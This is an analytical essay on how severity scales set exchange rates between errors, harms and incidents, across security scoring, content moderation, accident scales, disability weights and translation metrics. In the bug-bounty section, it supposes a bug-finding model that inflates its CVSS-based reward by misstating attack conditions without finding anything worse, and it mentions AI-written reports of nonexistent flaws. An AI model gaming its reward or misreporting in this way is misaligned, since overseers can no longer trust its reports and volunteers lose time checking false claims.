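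FIRST responds that the base score measures severity and was never meant to measure risk by itself. The score assumes a reasonable worst case, and FIRST says users should adjust it for their own systems and current threats. Version 4.0 labels each score with the kinds of information behind it, so readers can tell a base score from an adjusted one. It also lets users record that an attack could injure someone.

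This defence is sound as a matter of definition, but many people don't use the scores that way. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 59% of participants used CVSS to set priorities and 56% used it in risk assessment, while only 55% used at least one of the two optional adjustments at work. The defence also doesn't justify adding scores together, because rankings aren't additive, whether they rank severity or risk.

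The adjustments in version 3.1 were small. If nobody has written code to exploit a flaw, the score falls by 9%. A 9.8 becomes 8.92, which the formula rounds up to 9.0, so the flaw is still rated Critical. If an official fix is also available and the report is unconfirmed, the score drops only to 7.8. Version 4.0 gives threat information more influence, partly because users had complained that base scores were too high.

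Studies of real attacks suggest that severity alone predicts them poorly. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), which Mell and colleagues cite among other critical work, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci concluded that fixing a flaw just because its CVSS score was high was no better than picking flaws at random. The existence of working exploit code was a much better guide. They studied an earlier version of CVSS, but later versions of the base score still leave out whether anyone is attacking the flaw.

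FIRST has a separate system for that question, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that a vulnerability will be exploited within the next 30 days.

Probabilities, unlike severity scores, have a clear meaning when added. If a company has twenty flaws that each have a 5% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit one of them on average. But EPSS doesn't estimate damage. To compare many small flaws with one serious one, the company would have to multiply each probability by an estimate of the cost of an attack, which CVSS doesn't supply.

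In January 2025 the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program built into many devices and applications, publicly rejected CVSS. They publish a named severity level for each flaw instead. They argued that curl runs in too many different settings for one set of answers to describe them all. FIRST's worst-case rule does produce a score for such software, but that score may be far too high for most of the people who receive it.

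### When a higher rating earns more money

In a bug-bounty programme, a company pays outside researchers for reporting flaws, often at rates set by severity tier. A company that offers $500 for a Medium flaw and $10,000 for a Critical one values the second at twenty times the first, even if their CVSS scores are 5.3 and 9.8. Because the company has to pay these sums, their ratio probably reflects its priorities better than the ratio of the scores does.

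In *Vulnerability Severity Scoring and Bounties* (2016), another of the critiques cited in the NIST report, Nuthan Munaiah and Andrew Meneely found only a weak correlation between CVSS scores and the bounties actually paid.

Companies can also adjust the score to suit what they are protecting. HackerOne, a large bug-bounty platform, lets a company multiply the value of confidentiality, integrity or availability for each of its systems by 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5. If the rest of the calculation follows FIRST's formula, the small leak scores 6.1 on a system where confidentiality matters most, 4.6 where it matters little and 0 where it doesn't matter at all. This is a sensible way to account for context, although ease of attack still contributes most of any score above zero.

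When payment depends on the severity tier, the cross-site scripting flaw described earlier earns a Medium or a High payment depending on two questions that experienced analysts answer differently. The researcher has a financial reason to argue for the higher answers and the company for the lower ones, and the definitions are loose enough that both can do so without lying.

People can also choose the formula's inputs to get the score they want. One participant in the survey by Wunder and colleagues thought that the formula exaggerated a minor weakness, and brought the score down to Low by claiming that an attack would require physical access. That participant was trying to make the rating more accurate, but someone paid by severity can use the same method to raise it.

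Language models have made it much easier to produce a vulnerability report that looks serious. During 2025, curl's maintainers received a stream of AI-written reports of vulnerabilities that didn't exist, and volunteers had to spend time checking each one. The maintainers stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to submit poor reports.

The same incentive would arise in training if a bug-finding model filled in the CVSS answers for its own reports and received the score as a reward. The model could raise its reward by claiming that an attack needs no user interaction, without finding anything more serious. An independent analyst could prevent this by checking the answers, but a model rewarded for the total of its scores would still get more for two real small leaks than for one takeover.

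## Harm tiers for online content and severity scales for incidents

Social media companies publish long lists of forbidden content, and some sort it into tiers. They rarely say how much worse one tier is than another, whereas security teams at least start from an official severity score. The tiers mainly help companies decide which posts moderators look at first and what happens to the people who wrote them.

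### Tiers, strikes and views

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, divides several of its content policies into numbered tiers. Its hateful conduct policy forbids both comparing people to insects (Tier 1) and calling for a group to be excluded (Tier 2). Its dangerous organisations policy places the widest restrictions on what users may say in favour of Tier 1 groups, such as terrorist organisations. Meta publishes no point values for these tiers, and its policies do not equate Tier 1 of one policy with Tier 1 of another.

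Meta has far more reports than its moderators can read at once. It says it orders them by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely the post is to break a rule. Putting all reports in one queue means weighing these factors against each other, for instance by deciding how large an audience makes a mild post as urgent as a severe one. Meta hasn't published how it does this.

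Meta's penalties for users come closer to a points system. Under the schedule it introduced in February 2023, a first strike brought a warning, the next few could restrict a user's access to certain features, the seventh brought a one-day ban on posting and the tenth a 30-day ban. Severity affects whether Meta applies a strike, but each ordinary violation that receives a strike receives only one, whatever its tier. For the most serious content, such as child sexual exploitation, Meta disables the account without counting strikes. YouTube similarly terminates a channel after three strikes in 90 days, or immediately for severe abuse.

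Meta also reports *prevalence*, an estimate of the share of all content views that went to posts breaking a particular rule. A prevalence of 0.02% means two views in every 10,000. Because Meta publishes a separate figure for each policy area, it doesn't have to decide how much nudity is as bad as a given amount of terrorism. Within each area, however, every view counts equally, so a moderation team judged only on prevalence would score better by removing a mildly hateful post with a million viewers than a vicious one in a group of fifty.

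### What users consider severe

Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) studied how people judge online harm in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*. They interviewed 52 people over ten months and had them sort cards naming different kinds of content. They identified four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that affect how severe a case is, including the poster's intent, the scale of the harm, its urgency and the vulnerability of the victim.

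The framework does not assign points. It also suggests why a fixed number for each kind of content is awkward, since the same threat is worse if a hundred people send it or if the recipient is a child. *Initial tweet valence, abuse volume, and observer Dark Tetrad characteristics*, a study of abuse aimed at female celebrities on Twitter, found that people thought the abuse more severe when there was more of it and when the celebrity's own tweet had been friendly.

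Other researchers have applied the framework to automatic detection. *DISARM* (2022) used the four types of harm in its instructions to people labelling harmful memes. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024) objects that the framework is based on what users perceive rather than on observable features of the content. This is a problem for a classifier, which usually receives the post and little of its context.

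Members of the same group then tried to measure severity in numbers. Facebook had about 15,000 moderators for 2.7 billion monthly users, and in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) wanted to know what those moderators should deal with first. They surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. For each of 33 types of harmful content, chosen at random from 66, participants named a fine for the person who posted it and an amount Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, with a minimum of zero and no upper limit. They also rated how upsetting the content was on a five-point scale.

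Judged by US participants' answers about money, child exploitation imagery was almost 15 times as severe as "engagement abuse", which mostly means clickbait, but on the five-point scale it was only 1.88 times as severe. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the usual survey scale conceals how steeply severity rises. They are probably right that a scale ending at "extremely upsetting" compresses ratings of the worst content, although the two questions also asked about different things, money and feelings. The 1.88 also depends on numbering the five answers from 1 to 5. Numbering them from 0 to 4 would give about 2.5 from the same answers.

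The figure of 15 isn't an exact exchange rate either. To compare people who think in different currencies, the researchers subtracted each participant's lowest figure from all of that participant's figures and rescaled the results. This changes the ratios, as adding points to every weight does. If a participant's lowest fine was 100 dollars, fines of 200 and 1,000 become 100 and 900, so a ratio of five to one becomes nine to one. The researchers had also capped the top 5% of answers, because a few people entered sums like 10¹⁷ dollars, and capping tends to lower the ratios. It's hard to say which adjustment had more effect.

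Across all eight countries, severity grew roughly exponentially with rank:

severity = A × e^(k × rank)

Here the least severe type has rank 1 and the most severe has rank 66. Jiang and colleagues found a more gradual increase in severity than the word "exponential" may suggest. For the United States, k was 0.029, so each step up the ranking added about 3% and severity doubled every 24 places. In India, where k was 0.015, severity doubled every 46 places. The fitted American curve rises less than sevenfold from bottom to top, while MQM's default weights count a critical error 25 times as heavily as a minor one.

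Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such data to calculate how many cases of spam equal one case of child exploitation imagery, though they call this reductive. A platform that took the American figure literally would rather remove 16 clickbait posts than one image of a child being abused. Very few participants would have agreed to that, and I suspect no platform would either. Participants judged the right fine for one post at a time and were never asked about such a trade-off.

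The eight countries also ranked the 66 types of content differently. For 18 types, the highest and lowest national rankings were at least 33 places apart. The largest gap was 45 places, for both sexualized content about minors and depictions of self-injury. Countries agreed most about the extremes and least about the middle, and marijuana sales were the most disputed type. Some of this disagreement is noise, because each type received only about 100 ratings per country. But where neighbouring types differ by 3%, a 10% error in an average moves a type about three places, which is far too few to explain a gap of 45. A global platform with one set of severity weights would therefore apply some countries' priorities to all the others.

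### From graded levels to a cutoff

Companies that build on language models often buy moderation as a service. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety checks text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels*, the service grades each category separately as safe, low, medium or high. At launch, the company's *Public Preview* (2023) presented the severity scores as a way to limit and prioritize what human moderators review.

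The four names are based on a scale from 0 to 7. *2.1 Azure AI Content Safety Overview*, a study guide from Open Exam Prep, explains that the text service normally merges neighbouring levels and returns only 0, 2, 4 or 6. The customer then picks a threshold. According to the documentation for Bifrost, a tool for connecting applications to AI models, the "medium" setting blocks anything at 4 or above. Microsoft's *Model catalog content safety* gives medium as the default for text.

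Blocking by threshold depends only on the order of the levels, so renumbering them 0, 1, 10 and 500 and moving the threshold to 10 would block the same texts. A low score in one category also can't offset a high score in another, so a text that is too violent is blocked even if it contains no hate or sexual content. Customers can set a different threshold for each category, as WSO2's *Azure content safety* describes, so a medical service might allow more discussion of self-harm than a children's game would.

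The drawback of a threshold is that the filter uses only which side of it a text falls on. It treats medium and high alike, and lets through any number of texts rated low. An error matters only if it moves a text across the threshold. If the classifier rates a text 4 when it should be 3, the returned value rises from 2 to 4 and the filter blocks the text. If it rates a text 5 when it should be 4, the customer sees no difference, because both ratings are returned as 4.

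The numbers start to matter when someone does arithmetic with them. *Azure content safety*, the documentation for a software wrapper from Mozilla.ai, describes an overall score that takes either the highest level across the four categories or their mean, and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The choice looks like a technical detail. Take one text with severe violence and nothing else, and another with a little of everything:

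| | Hate | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text C | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Text D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Text C is much worse when judged by its highest level, but Text D is worse when judged by the mean. A cutoff of 2 on the mean would block Text D and let Text C through. The mean is an additive score, so one high rating (6) counts as much as three low ones (2 each). Microsoft's levels describe increasing harm in words, and those descriptions give no basis for treating high as three times as bad as low.

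### A predicted report on X

X, formerly Twitter, has published the weights its ranking system uses. For each post and each user who might see it, a trained model estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply, share it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, called the 2023 release of these weights the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. He also noted that the company kept the weights apart from the code because it adjusted them so often.

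In that 2023 version, a report had a weight of −369 and milder negative feedback −74, according to PostEverywhere, a company that sells social media tools. X published new ranking code in May 2026, which *X just open sourced its algorithm* describes as one large model with a few pipes around it. Mintlify's documentation of the scoring code shows a named weight for reports, but the file with its value was missing. X added the parameters that weight each signal in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Several Slashdot readers objected that outsiders can't check whether X runs the published code.

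*X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists the August values. These are the ones that matter most here, with the latest values reported by the user Peter Mick in early December in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*:

| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Block | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute | −58.8 | −58.8 |
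| Report | −234 | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code, explains that the formula uses the chance that one particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes and reports the post has already received. This is why the many users who divided 234 by 0.5 were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of replying, which has a weight of 5. Together these add 0.1 points at the August weights. A one in 2,340 chance of a report cancels this. If the viewer also has a 1% chance of copying the link, the total rises to 0.3, and the post can have three times the risk of a report before its score falls below zero. This is another example of compensation, because a post that some viewers find outrageous enough to report can still rank well if enough of them are likely to pass it on. The ratio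 of 468 applies to predicted likes and predicted reports.

The weight on a report is also a poor measure of how bad X considers one. According to a comment in the code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it occurs. Reports are so rare that their probability would hardly affect the score without a very large multiplier. Mixing value and frequency may also explain why the penalty for a mute is nearly twice the penalty for a block, although blocking someone seems more drastic. Anyone who read the list as a severity scale would rank the two wrongly, or at least couldn't tell from the numbers which is worse.

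When a post's weighted sum is negative, the system maps it to a narrow range just above zero. These posts keep their order relative to one another but rank below every post with a positive sum. To keep out its worst content, X also uses separate filters that can remove a post whatever its score. The filters are stricter for posts from people the viewer doesn't follow.

Mick's figures also show that the exchange rate between two events can change while the weight for the more serious one stays the same. The report weight stayed at −234 from August to December while the like weight rose by 42%, so the ratio fell from 468 to about 330. Over the same period, the "not interested" weight went from −43.2 to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and then −55.72, so a report was worth 5.4 "not interested" clicks in August and 4.2 in December. The first two changes to that weight are increases in size of exactly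 10%, which looks more like engineers adjusting a number and watching the results than reassessing harm.

People who post on X respond to the weights, even though the weights don't train the model that makes the predictions. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, relayed that a copied link was worth 40 times as much as a like. According to Mick, by late November X had written labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. Under X's description of the reply label, predicted replies no longer count for posts with that label, but Mick couldn't confirm from the public code that the final switch for this was on.

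### Scales for accidents, medical errors and crimes

Safety regulators have used severity levels for longer than social media companies have, and a few of their scales specify how much severity increases from one level to the next. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990, runs from 1 to 7. Its designers intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. For releases of radioactive material, the levels correspond to physical amounts, measured as the equivalent amount of iodine-131. A level 5 release is in the hundreds of terabecquerels, a level 6 release in the thousands and a level 7 release in the tens of thousands or more.

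The level numbers are therefore closer to logarithms than to points. Averaging them treats a level 7 accident as 1.4 times as bad as a level 5 accident, but on this scale it is about 100 times as bad.

Even here, the factor of ten holds for only part of the scale. At the lower levels, an event can be rated because safety systems failed, without any release or injury, and it isn't obvious what "ten times as severe" would mean for a failed backup pump. The top level has no upper limit, so Chernobyl and Fukushima are both level 7. Japanese authorities estimated in 2011 that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl, a difference that would have put Chernobyl at level 8 if the scale had continued in steps of ten.

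The medication error index of the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) has nine categories but doesn't set a numerical distance between them. Category A covers circumstances that could lead to an error. In B, an error occurs but doesn't reach the patient. Errors in C and D reach the patient without causing harm, those in E and F cause temporary harm, those in G cause permanent harm, those in H require staff to intervene to keep the patient alive, and those in I contribute to a death.

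Turning these letters into the numbers 1 to 9 would score a death as nine times as bad as a hazard that never led to an error. It would also make H worse than G by a fixed amount, although a patient who needed resuscitation (H) may recover fully and one with permanent harm (G) will not. The order of G and H is therefore debatable, and the numbers would hide that. The category also depends on luck. A tenfold overdose is a B if a nurse notices it in time and an I if nobody does and the patient dies, but a hospital trying to prevent overdoses learns much the same from both.

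Lawrence Sherman, Peter Neyroud and Eleanor Neyroud wanted a severity scale whose scores could legitimately be added up. Their *Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (2016) weights each offence by the number of days in prison that sentencing guidelines in England and Wales set as the starting point for a first offender. Murder counts as 5,475 days (15 years) and rape as 1,825 (five years). For offences that bring only a fine, the index uses the number of days someone would have to work to pay it. A police force can then add up the days for a whole district and see a rise in rape reflected in the total, even when there are thousands of thefts.

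The total has a real unit, and the weights come from a public process. But in the index, three rapes count as much as one murder, and the people who wrote the sentencing guidelines were deciding a fair sentence for one offender, not comparing groups of victims.

| Comparison | Ratio from numbering the levels | Ratio the scale supports |
|---|---|---|
| INES, level 7 to level 5 | 1.4 | about 100, for releases |
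| NCC MERP, category I to category A | 9 | none |
| Azure, high to low | 3 | none |
| Cambridge index, murder to rape | no levels | 3, from sentences |

### Severity levels for AI incidents

Scales for AI incidents are newer and mostly resemble the medication index. In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly rich countries, defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and a hazard as one in which it plausibly could. A serious incident involves consequences such as a death or a grave violation of human rights. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The OECD's common reporting framework of February 2025 includes severity among its 29 criteria but gives no multiplier between the levels.

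The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and to rate how severe the harm was. It can sort far more reports than a small team could read. The ratings can only be as good as the reports, many of which are news stories written before anyone knew the full damage. The ratings are useful for finding the most severe cases, but an average severity for a year would depend on how the tracker's designers numbered the levels.

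The European Union's AI Act has a single threshold. An incident is "serious" if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition doesn't rank these consequences. A discriminatory hiring tool and a fatal medical malfunction can both qualify, and a count of serious incidents would give each one point.

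The Act gives companies at most two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. These deadlines are the only numbers attached to the categories, but they probably reflect how quickly the authorities need to act, since a failing power grid can do more damage while the report is on its way. A score that treated severity as inversely proportional to the deadline would rate a disruption of infrastructure as five times as bad as a death.

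The same thing can happen less visibly with the OECD's levels. A developer who wants to penalize a model for the harm it causes in simulated tasks might assign 1 to an incident, 2 to a serious incident and 3 to a disaster, because training requires numbers and these are the obvious ones. One disaster would then carry the same penalty as three ordinary incidents. With 1, 10 and 100, it would carry the same penalty as a hundred. Both scales fit the OECD's definitions, which only rank the levels. The numbering would therefore set how many incidents count as being as bad as a disaster, without anyone having decided it.

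## Ways of choosing the exchange rate

Designers of a severity scale can choose its exchange rate in several ways. Because these methods answer different questions, two careful teams may arrive at different rates for the same errors without either making a mistake.

### Committees and stability tests

The simplest method is to have a committee agree on a set of weights, drawing on its members' experience of the errors. The weights show what exchange rate the members would accept, which is most useful if they are also the people affected by it. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, written for British civil servants, separates two roles: subject experts judge how well each option performs, and the people with a stake in the decision set the weights. For a medical translation, linguists would mark the errors and the client would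 decide how many awkward phrases are as bad as one wrong dose.

Another method is to choose the weight that best separates the systems under comparison, as Freitag and colleagues did when they set it at five. This requires only error counts for several systems over many texts, with no judgment of how bad any error is. If the major weight is very high, the ranking depends on a few rare errors, which may be distributed differently in the next sample. If it is very low, differences in how evaluators mark small slips can outweigh everything else. The best value is in between and gives the clearest ranking from limited data.

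That can produce weights nobody would defend. *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* describes a safeguard for indexes in general, in which software searches for the weights that best separate the options but stays within minimum and maximum values based on expert opinion.

### Six texts, two rates

The next two methods need another measurement to compare with the error counts. Suppose an agency has six translations of equal length. An evaluator has counted the errors in each, the client has rated each from 0 to 100, and a reviser has recorded how many minutes each one took to correct.

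| | Minor errors | Major errors | Client's rating | Minutes to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 2 | 0 | 91 | 9 |
| Text 2 | 8 | 0 | 77 | 21 |
| Text 3 | 2 | 1 | 72 | 13 |
| Text 4 | 8 | 1 | 62 | 23 |
| Text 5 | 2 | 2 | 58 | 14 |
| Text 6 | 8 | 2 | 46 | 28 |

Regression finds the weights that bring the error counts as close as possible to the ratings. Software usually does this, but here simple averages give the same answer, because each number of major errors occurs once with two minor errors and once with eight. The texts with eight minor errors have an average rating of 61.7, and those with two have 73.7. Six extra minor errors therefore cost 12 rating points, or 2 points each. The texts with two major errors average 52 and those with none average 84, so each major error costs 16 points:

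rating ≈ 93.7 − 2 × minor errors − 16 × major errors

One major error lowers the rating as much as eight minor ones. The same calculation for the reviser's time gives:

minutes ≈ 5 + 2 × minor errors + 3 × major errors

The five minutes are presumably for reading the text. Here the exchange rate is only 1.5, because putting back a missing "not" doesn't take much longer than rewriting a clumsy phrase.

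Both rates are correct, but the first reflects how the client judges a text as it stands, and the second reflects the work needed to fix it. An agency that revises everything before delivery would rather receive Text 5 than Text 2, because Text 5 takes 14 minutes to fix and Text 2 takes 21. A buyer who publishes translations unrevised would rather have Text 2. MQM's default rate of five ranks the texts 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 6, which matches neither the ratings nor the repair times.

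Each method also has weaknesses. Ratings depend on the raters' habits and training, and if the scale stops at zero, more errors can't lower the score of a text already rated zero. Repair time doesn't measure the harm done by errors that nobody repairs. Among real texts, unlike the invented ones, bad translations tend to have more errors of both kinds, so it is hard to tell how much each kind lowers the rating.

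### What an ordering leaves open

Experts often find it easier to say which of two texts is worse than to score either. Suppose the client had only ranked the six texts, with Text 1 best and Text 6 worst. If a minor error adds 1 point to the penalty and a major error adds *w*, Text 3 must have a larger penalty than Text 2, so 2 + *w* must be more than 8. Any weight above 6, such as 7, 70 or 700, satisfies this and every other comparison in the ranking.

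The ranking by repair time fits any positive weight below 3. An ordering can rule out some rates, but it can't choose among the rest. Ranking more texts would narrow the range, especially pairs that are close in quality. The designers of CVSS had similar freedom when they fitted their formula to experts' severity levels.

### Disability weights

Health researchers have worked for decades to quantify how bad different outcomes are. They measure the burden of disease in disability-adjusted life years, which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health. They multiply each year in poor health by a disability weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The ratio of two disability weights is an exchange rate between illnesses.

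For *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (2015), Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues surveyed the public in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. They described two people with different health problems and asked which was healthier. They then used a statistical method called probit regression to turn the answers into distances, placing two conditions further apart the more often people agreed on which was worse. But these distances had no zero point, so they couldn't show that one condition was ten times as bad as another.

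To fix the scale, the researchers asked a second kind of question, about which of two health programmes had done more good. One had saved 1,000 people from an illness that kills quickly, and the other had saved between 1,500 and 10,000 people from a lifelong condition that isn't fatal. Roughly speaking, someone who thinks preventing 5,000 cases of the condition is as good as preventing 1,000 deaths gives it a weight of 0.2.

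The number of people helped had surprisingly little effect on the answers. When the second programme helped 10,000 people instead of 1,500, the share choosing it rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated participants and 19 among the most educated. So Haagsma and colleagues used the scale of an earlier global study instead and fitted their distances to it. Their final weights run from 0.004 for mildly impaired distance vision to 0.677 for severe multiple sclerosis, a ratio of about 170 that depends heavily on the earlier study.

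Results also vary with the method and the people asked. *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) compared 22 studies and found weights for severe gastroenteritis ranging from 0.061 to 0.393. In the first global study, from 1996, ten medical experts valued 483 conditions. They used trade-off questions for fewer than 1% of these and marked the rest on a visual scale.

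A designer of error weights could borrow the general approach by multiplying the chance that an error in each tier causes harm by how serious that harm would be. The resulting weights would measure what most people think severity weights already measure. But someone would have to trace errors to their consequences, which translation evaluators rarely do.

### Asking what someone would give up

The obvious way to get a client's exchange rate is to ask how important major errors are compared with minor ones. Suppose the client says "five times as important". The six texts contain 30 minor errors and six major ones. If the client means that one major error is as bad as five minor ones, the rate is five. If the client means that major errors as a group matter five times as much as minor errors as a group, the rate is 25. The client may not have thought about which of these they mean.

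Decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options when goals conflict, has a way around this. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) showed how people can systematically question themselves about what they would trade for what. Keeney's *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002) defines a trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to make up for a loss on another. An exchange rate between errors is a trade-off in this sense. *How to support the application of multiple criteria decision analysis?* distinguishes weights that express trade-offs from coefficients of importance, a difference that only a minority of the publications it reviews discuss. It also notes that any method that lets a gain on one objective compensate for a loss on another needs trade-offs. Additive scores allow such compensation.

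Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, explain the problem with an example about renting a flat. For one tenant, a rent cut from $300 to $280 is worth as much as living 5 miles from work instead of 15. Analysts usually score each feature from 0 for the worst level to 100 for the best. If the $20 cut adds 10 points on the rent scale and living 10 miles closer adds 50 on the distance scale, rent needs five times the weight of distance to make the two equal. But if every available flat is between 5 and 15 miles from work, living 10 miles closer adds 100 points, and rent needs ten times the weight. The tenant's preferences are the same in both cases, so a single answer to "How important is rent?" can't give both weights.

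People don't make this adjustment by themselves. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had students weigh the features of flats and of sites for gas plants, then changed the range of one feature and asked again. The students had explicit instructions to take ranges into account, but their weights didn't change as they should have. When the researchers doubled one range in a simpler test with cars and asked whether the weights should change, most participants said no.

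*Swing weighting* includes each feature's range in the question. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, a study of lung cancer patients' preferences, describes the usual steps. Participants see how far each feature could improve, from its worst level to its best, and rank these improvements, or "swings". The most valuable swing gets 100 points, and participants rate the others against it.

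Across the six texts, the number of minor errors ranges from two to eight, and the number of major errors from zero to two. The client imagines a text with eight minor errors and two major ones, and decides whether to remove six minor errors or both major ones first. Suppose the client gives 100 points to removing the two major errors and 30 to removing the six minor ones. That is 50 points per major error and 5 per minor error, so the exchange rate is ten minor errors to one major error.

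If the worst text had four major errors instead of two, removing them all should be worth twice as much, and the minor swing should fall from 30 to 15 on the 100-point scale. A client who gave 100 and 30 again out of habit would value each major error at 25 points. The rate would drop to five although the client had not changed their mind about any error. The Government Analysis Function warns that people may make the same mistake with safety, giving it a very high weight because of its name even when the options hardly differ in safety.

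The most direct method is to have the client compare texts, without assigning points to errors. The evaluator shows the client one text with a major error and another with, say, four minor errors, then varies the number of minor errors until the client has no preference. If that happens at 12, the exchange rate is 12. A reward function already in use also implies an exchange rate, which anyone who has its severity weights can calculate.

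These questions work better than ratings of importance, but not perfectly. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments in which importance ratings did not change with the range at all. Weights from swing and trade-off questions did, but less than they should have. Trade-off questions also gave more weight to the most important feature than the other methods did. A sensible check is to ask about the same errors over two different ranges and see whether the exchange rate stays the same.

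Asked how many minor errors equal one major error, the client will sometimes answer "it depends". The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to take this seriously, because adding up weighted scores is valid only if the trade-off between two criteria doesn't depend on a third. A fixed exchange rate can't represent a client who would accept ten clumsy phrases to remove one major error from an otherwise sound text, but would see no point in fixing either if the text also contained a critical error.

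### Stated weight and actual influence

A tier's influence on a ranking depends on its weight and on how much its error count varies between systems. If every system made exactly two major errors per page, raising the major weight from 5 to 5,000 would not change the ranking.

When the counts of minor and major errors are uncorrelated, each tier contributes the square of its weight times the variance of its count to the variance of the total score. In the six texts, the variance is 9 for minor errors and two thirds for major ones. At an exchange rate of five, each tier supplies 30 penalty points in total, but major errors account for 65% of the variance in scores, compared with 14% at a rate of 1.5.

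The English-to-German results from Freitag and colleagues show a similar difference. Minor and major errors each accounted for about half of the seven machine systems' penalty points. But the best and worst systems differed by 0.79 points per segment on major errors and only 0.18 on minor ones, so most of the gap between them came from major errors.

Correlations can give a misleading exchange rate. Kocmi and colleagues found that annotators' scores had a correlation of −0.52 with the number of major errors and −0.20 with the number of minor ones. The first is 2.6 times the second, but the weights that best matched the scores had a ratio of 4.8. A correlation depends on how much each count varies, so the ratio of two correlations doesn't measure how much one major error counts relative to one minor error.

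Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, studied this problem in indexes that combine several measures into one score. They defined a component's influence as the share of the variance in the final score expected to disappear if the component were fixed, and rescaled these shares to add up to 1. The Resource Governance Index, which rates 58 countries on how openly they manage oil, gas and mining, gives reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and three other components 0.2 each. Reporting had an influence of 0.30, barely more than the 0.28 of one component with half its weight. Countries that did well on one component tended to do well on the others, so the weights had little effect on the result. In an index of how well land retains water, five components with equal weights had influences from 0.10 to 0.31.

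Becker and colleagues also calculated which weights would produce the intended influence. In the governance index, one component would have needed a weight of −0.46, which means countries would have lost points for better safeguards. They recommend using such calculations to understand an index but warn against applying the results blindly. The warning applies even more strongly to severity weights, because a weight set this way, like one chosen for stable rankings, would change whenever systems made fewer major errors.

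### One public rate or several

Because so many methods are defensible, there is a good case for fixing one rate and publishing it. Readers could then compare scores from different companies, which was impossible with the old translation scorecards because there were so many altered versions. A fixed rate also stops people from choosing the weights after seeing the results. Text 5 beats Text 2 at any rate below three and loses at any rate above it, so a vendor who sees the error counts before setting the rate can decide which text wins.

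Health researchers have had the same debate. In a 2014 review, Haagsma and colleagues saw advantages in using one set of disability weights everywhere, because it makes results comparable, but added that practical limits and cultural differences matter too. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, questioned whether the global weights represent the preferences of poor communities, and surveyed one in Cape Town to find out. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, produced a separate national set from 3,994 people's answers, although the Netherlands had already taken part in the European survey.

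The 2015 survey offers some support for sharing weights, since the four countries' comparisons of health problems had correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 with one another. But the countries were comparing the same health problems, whereas the consequences of a translation error depend on the text. In a novel, a coat of the wrong colour may matter less than three clumsy sentences, so a rate of five would be too high. The same rate would be far too low for a drug label, where a wrong dose is worse than any number of clumsy sentences.

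In *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's research centre, Kovacic tells index builders that no weighting method suits every case and that they should be open about their choices. For translation, that could mean one published rate for each kind of text, fixed before anyone sees the results. Publishing the error counts as well would let a reader who disagrees with the rate try another.

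## How far rankings depend on the weights

A vendor can gain from choosing the weights only if the choice changes the ranking, and often it doesn't. If one system makes fewer errors than another in every tier, it *dominates* the other and scores better under any positive weights.

The weights matter when one system makes fewer major errors and the other makes fewer minor ones. With a minor weight of 1 and a major weight of *w*, the two systems tie when

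minor₁ + *w* × major₁ = minor₂ + *w* × major₂

Solving for *w* gives the break-even weight:

break-even weight = (minor₁ − minor₂) ÷ (major₂ − major₁)

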